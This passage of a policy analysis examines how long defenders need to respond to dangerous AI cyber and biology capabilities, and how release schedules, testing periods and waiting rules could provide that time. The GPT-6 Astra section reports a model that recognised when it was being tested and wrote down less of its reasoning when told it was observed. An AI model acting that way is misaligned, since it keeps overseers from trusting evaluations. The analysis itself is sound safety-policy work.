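These cyber estimates can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, and AISI says this about its own estimate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that measures how often the model refuses, not how capable it is. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes closer to measuring the lag, because the fine-tuned model came close to o3 in biology less than four months after o3's release. But the study covers one open-weight model from 2025, trained by the company that also built o3, so it is weak evidence of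 how quickly an outsider would catch up today.

The leading developers may not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models can need far less computing power than general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A small laboratory could build a dangerous tool of that kind before any large developer had a reason to test for it, and L would then be zero. A lead may also be less useful in biology. A company with the best hacking model can use it to find and repair flaws, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

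## How much time defenders need, and which schedules provide it

Attackers can try to misuse a hosted model from the day of its release, and open-weight models of equal capability have recently followed about four to seven months later. Defenders can easily put some protections in place in that time. For example, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, but can't get thousands of hospitals to repair their software that quickly.

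### Where each protection acts

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and his co-authors follow a harm through five stages. A developer builds a capability, the capability reaches users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restricting access and filtering out misuse act early in this chain, because they change what the model will do and for whom. Bernardi and his co-authors recommend adding protections that still work once the capability has spread:

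- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier for the person attempting it, for instance by keeping a necessary material out of reach. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does this.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Repairing a software flaw is a defence, and so is training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation.

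Avoidance and defence must be working by the day an attacker could first succeed (L + A). A remedy can come slightly later, as long as it works before the first harm spreads. If criminals lock a hospital's records on day 31 and the software repair arrives on day 81, a backup that restores the records within two days still prevents most of the damage. Defenders who miss the deadline can therefore fall back on remedies, but these work poorly for stolen data, which nobody can take back, and for epidemics.

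### Response times

Restricting access takes almost no time while the developer controls the model, but the decision can take much longer. In June 2026, the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show before a general release. Without a standard for release, D has no obvious end.

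Preparing misuse filters takes days if the developer only has to extend filters it already runs, and weeks or months if it has to build them. OpenAI said its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of work. Z.ai spent two weeks on its safeguards for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's testers still got past most of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from TechTrenches, says the pause covers some newer models until the misuse filters improve.

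Repairing software across many organisations usually takes months. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw. A company with a strong model and its own engineers can fix many flaws in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Most hospitals and small firms don't have such a model or the engineers to use it.

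Organisations also complete a repair at different times. If half of those still vulnerable install the fix in each 30-day period, a quarter remain vulnerable after 60 days, and it takes about 200 days to get down to 1%. Publishing the fix helps attackers too, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed, so A may shrink just as the slowest part of R begins.

Biological measures vary the most in how long they take. A firm that already screens DNA orders could add a newly dangerous sequence to its list within days. But an attacker can look for a firm that doesn't screen, and getting every supplier to do so would probably take years because it depends on laws in many countries. Vaccines are also slow. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorisation.

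### Ways to gain time

The earlier slow-repair example, which uses invented figures, shows how much each measure can add. Testers need 14 days, the decision takes 7 and the repair takes 60. Attackers get access on day 10 and need 21 days to do harm.

| Change to the schedule | Day protection works | Day harm becomes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 31 | Too late by 50 |
| Testers find the capability in a checkpoint 50 days earlier | 31 | 31 | Just in time |
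| The developer tests for 28 days before release | 81 | 49 | Too late by 32 |
| Defenders get the model on day 0 and start repairs on day 7, with public release on day 60 | 67 | 81 | In time by 14 |
| The developer warns defenders as soon as the test succeeds | 74 | 31 | Too late by 43 |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Testing checkpoints lets defenders start their whole response earlier without delaying the release. This saves time only if the checkpoint already shows the dangerous skill, because the finished model may succeed at a task that an early copy fails. Early tests also matter because a model's weights could be stolen before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that just storing a powerful model's weights can be a serious risk, and recommends earlier tests and better forecasts before training begins.

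In this example, a fixed testing period before release is too short for the repair, but it still improves the decision about whether to release on schedule. The developer knows the result on day 14, so it can postpone the release when it decides on day 21, a week before the planned date.

Giving defenders the model first lets them start repairs earlier and delays attackers' access, but the model could leak. If 40 organisations have access and each has an independent 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. Sharing the model with fewer organisations reduces this risk but leaves out many of the people who maintain vulnerable software.

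An early warning takes little effort, but in this example it only removes the seven days of decision time. It would save more time if it came before the tests were finished. A warning can also go to competitors. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever a developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, other developers are told and pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. That would lengthen L where someone else might release an equal model, which a developer can't prevent alone. But it depends on every important competitor taking part.

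Governments could receive a warning too. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the US administration was considering early access to new models for government review, possibly overseen by the National Security Agency and others. The review would not necessarily block a release. Without a block, it would gain time only if the agencies used what they learned to start work on defenses.

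Repeat tests deal with a different problem, a new method that makes an already released model dangerous. L is then zero, and defenders may not notice the danger until the next test. Suppose they then need 13 days to test, decide and respond, and attackers need 5 days to do harm. The average period without protection is

average wait for the next test + 13 − 5

Testing every six months leaves about 99 days of danger. Monthly tests reduce this to 23 days, and weekly tests to 11 or 12. Even a test on the day the method appears leaves 8 days. Repeat tests shorten the exposure, but they prevent it only if defenders respond faster than attackers act.

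### Claude Mythos Preview, February to August 2026

Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave a limited number of partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. TechTrenches reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". About four months after internal use began, AI Futures Project still counted Mythos as unreleased.

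GLM-5.3, which almost matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, became available in late August. Measured against that release, Anthropic had a lead of about six months from its first internal use of Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners had four to five months, and anyone who had to wait until June had two or three. These figures are rough because GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks.

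The partners found at least 10,000 vulnerabilities in those four to five months. To repair them all in that time, maintainers would have had to fix at least 65 to 85 a day, and users would then have had to install the fixes. Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them, so defenders probably spent part of their lead waiting for maintainers to produce fixes.

At least five weeks also passed between Anthropic's first internal use and the announcement. Anthropic needed some of that time for its own tests, but the partners would have gained a week for repairs for each week they started sooner. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, an online post, recommends making this kind of release standard. It argues that the programme has already helped by showing people in advance how sharply cyber capability had risen.

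For software flaws, this is the best example so far of a schedule that allows for a slow response. It worked partly because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. If one of them had released an equally capable model in May, the partners would have had only a few weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI handled its own powerful cyber model differently. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, and on 3 September it began rolling it out.

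The first customers were a limited set of organisations, and ordinary subscribers were due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers had access to the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI finished its restrictions in the 27 days between the warning and the rollout, helped by the filters and monitors it had built for earlier models. A large programme of repairs would have taken longer. Outside defenders knew that a dangerous model was coming, but most couldn't use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Once the model was public, they depended on OpenAI's filters to keep A long.

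Doubts about other risks remained at the release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. These doubts mainly concern how Astra behaves on its own, but a low capability score is also harder to trust when a model can recognise tests.

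OpenAI has since become more willing to wait. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) says that the company held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

### What the developers' rules require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine say when or how often they will test, and seven promise to draw out a model's full capability. The five that do not make this promise are Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

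The promises differ in strength. OpenAI's policy calls for testing with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, plus fine-tuning if OpenAI intends to release the weights. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning and multi-agent systems, with resources scaled to those of the attackers Microsoft is considering. In Google DeepMind's policy, the company says only that it seeks to give the model appropriate scaffolding. The European Commission's Code is the most demanding, since it asks for at least state-of-the-art elicitation and for techniques that reduce the risk of sandbagging.

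The table shows when some of these rules call for another test, and whether a better tool or method triggers one if the weights haven't changed.

| Rules | When to test again | Do better tools or methods count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | Yes, by the calendar |
| OpenAI, version 2 | For new frontier models, significant changes in deployment, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Mainly when OpenAI makes the change |
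| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Only as part of a new version |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | Yes, including fine-tuning and tooling |
| Amazon | Before major updates that could meaningfully raise capability | Only as part of Amazon's own update |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Not as a separate trigger |
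| EU Code | At set points based on time, computing, access or tools, with an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | Yes |

Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, and OpenAI has added the stage reviews described above. California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

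Most of these rules reliably cover new weights but not outsiders' tools. Even under the stricter rules, if a scaffold appears on a public website the day after a test, the developer may not examine it for six months. That is about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. More also changes within a fixed interval as development speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If other developers have sped up similarly, a six-month interval now allows about as much progress as a year-long one did then.

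Developers could keep the six-monthly review for thorough tests and run a small set of automated tests whenever a promising new scaffold appears. The Code allows this because its lighter tests between full assessments don't have to meet its standards for a full evaluation.

### The time outside testers receive

Outside testers usually get less than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code considers appropriate. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the cases with a published duration. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked only some of it. Many developers publish no duration, so the listed cases may not be typical.

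In 2025, METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and worked on it for three weeks. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days. In February 2026, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and in April, SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 for eight days. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were therefore not unusual. The testers and their tasks differ, so these cases don't establish a trend, but all of the 2026 periods are much shorter than the Code's four weeks.

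Testers who get access to a model for only a short time may produce no result. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that designing the necessary experiments would take significant time. A developer can reduce this risk by giving testers an early checkpoint on which to prepare their tools. The testers can then spend the last days testing the final model, which may differ from the checkpoint.

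Outside evaluators are beginning to get longer access, but for a different purpose. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The teams will first examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This work won't directly show how much an attacker could get from a model, but a similar arrangement for misuse testing would remove the rush before each release.

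### A minimum wait before internal use

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests requiring a testing period by law. Under the proposal, which she published on 11 November, the wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and files its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor.
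2. For the length of the wait, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may continue to train it.
3. After the wait, staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a new model could stop another that was already causing damage.

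Wang also considered blocking further training, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms could accumulate during the delay. She expects that the wait will need to be longer because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory, are harder to find in a short test.

Ten calendar days contain at most eight business days, so the opening wait would be too short for the evaluation the Code describes. A 90-day wait would leave ample time. Neither would necessarily delay attackers, since the rule governs use inside the company. If the developer already planned six weeks of internal use before a release, a ten-day wait would change L only if it pushed the release back. The wait would help against misuse mainly by giving testers guaranteed time before a new model reached many employees,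 any of whom might leak it or have their account stolen.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law to slow AI's contribution to its own development. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using the new model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The article also reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

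This is narrower than Wang's rule, which would stop all internal use except testing. It also leaves the company to decide which research counts as safety work. TechTrenches objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's dates. Filing a hash with an auditor would partly address this.

The effect of such a wait on the pace of AI development is uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated it using a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but they suggest that such a wait would slow developers less than it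 first appears.

### The case against delay

Delaying a release also delays the model's benefits. AI Futures Project adds that a large gap between companies' internal models and public ones makes it harder for society to understand what is coming, concentrates power in a few companies, and makes the eventual release a bigger jump. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore change Amodei's proposal to require that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before its developer may use it to build a successor.

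Patel's change has a drawback for preventing misuse, because attackers would get the model along with everyone else. AI Futures Project accepts that delay helps prevent misuse in the near term, but considers the effect unclear over the next one to five years and probably bad after that. It concludes that public release is better by most people's values, except for someone focused narrowly on human misuse over weeks or months. Repairs and filters operate on that timescale, so its argument is weak against a short delay for a specific task and much stronger against holding a model back indefinitely.

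Competitors may not wait, and a company that delays loses customers and researchers to those that don't. According to WPXI, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

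A competitor's release also limits what the delay can achieve. In the slow-repair example, holding the model back for 90 extra days moved the deadline to day 121. If a competitor publishes an equal model on day 40, the deadline moves up to day 61 and the repair is 20 days late. From day 40, the delay gives little protection from attackers who can use the other model, but still keeps a useful tool from defenders. A developer should review the delay whenever an equal model appears elsewhere.

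In cyber security, the best objection to delaying a model's release is that defenders need the model too. Giving defenders early access helps only those who are chosen to receive it. The objection is weaker in biology. AI Futures Project thinks that attackers probably have a greater advantage there than in cyber security, but that a developer can make the model refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders much. Filtering biology requests can therefore often replace a long delay, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers.

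### Matching the schedule to the response

The ranges below are estimates based on the cases above. They assume that an open-weight equal follows in four to seven months.

| Time needed to respond | Typical protection | Schedule that suits it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Withdrawing a hosted model, switching on a finished filter | About four weeks of tests before release, then frequent short tests and a quick check of every important new scaffold | Once anyone can download the weights |
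| Two weeks to three months | Building and testing a new filter | Tests on checkpoints during training, with release only after the filter works | If a competitor releases an equal model without a filter |
| Two to six months | Repairing software across many organisations | Access for defenders as soon as testers confirm the capability, early warning to maintainers, and a delayed or restricted public release | If the model leaks, or repairs take longer than the open-weight lag |
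| More than six months | DNA screening by all suppliers, new vaccines, replacing old equipment | Work that starts from forecasts, before the model exists | If defenders wait for a test result before they begin |
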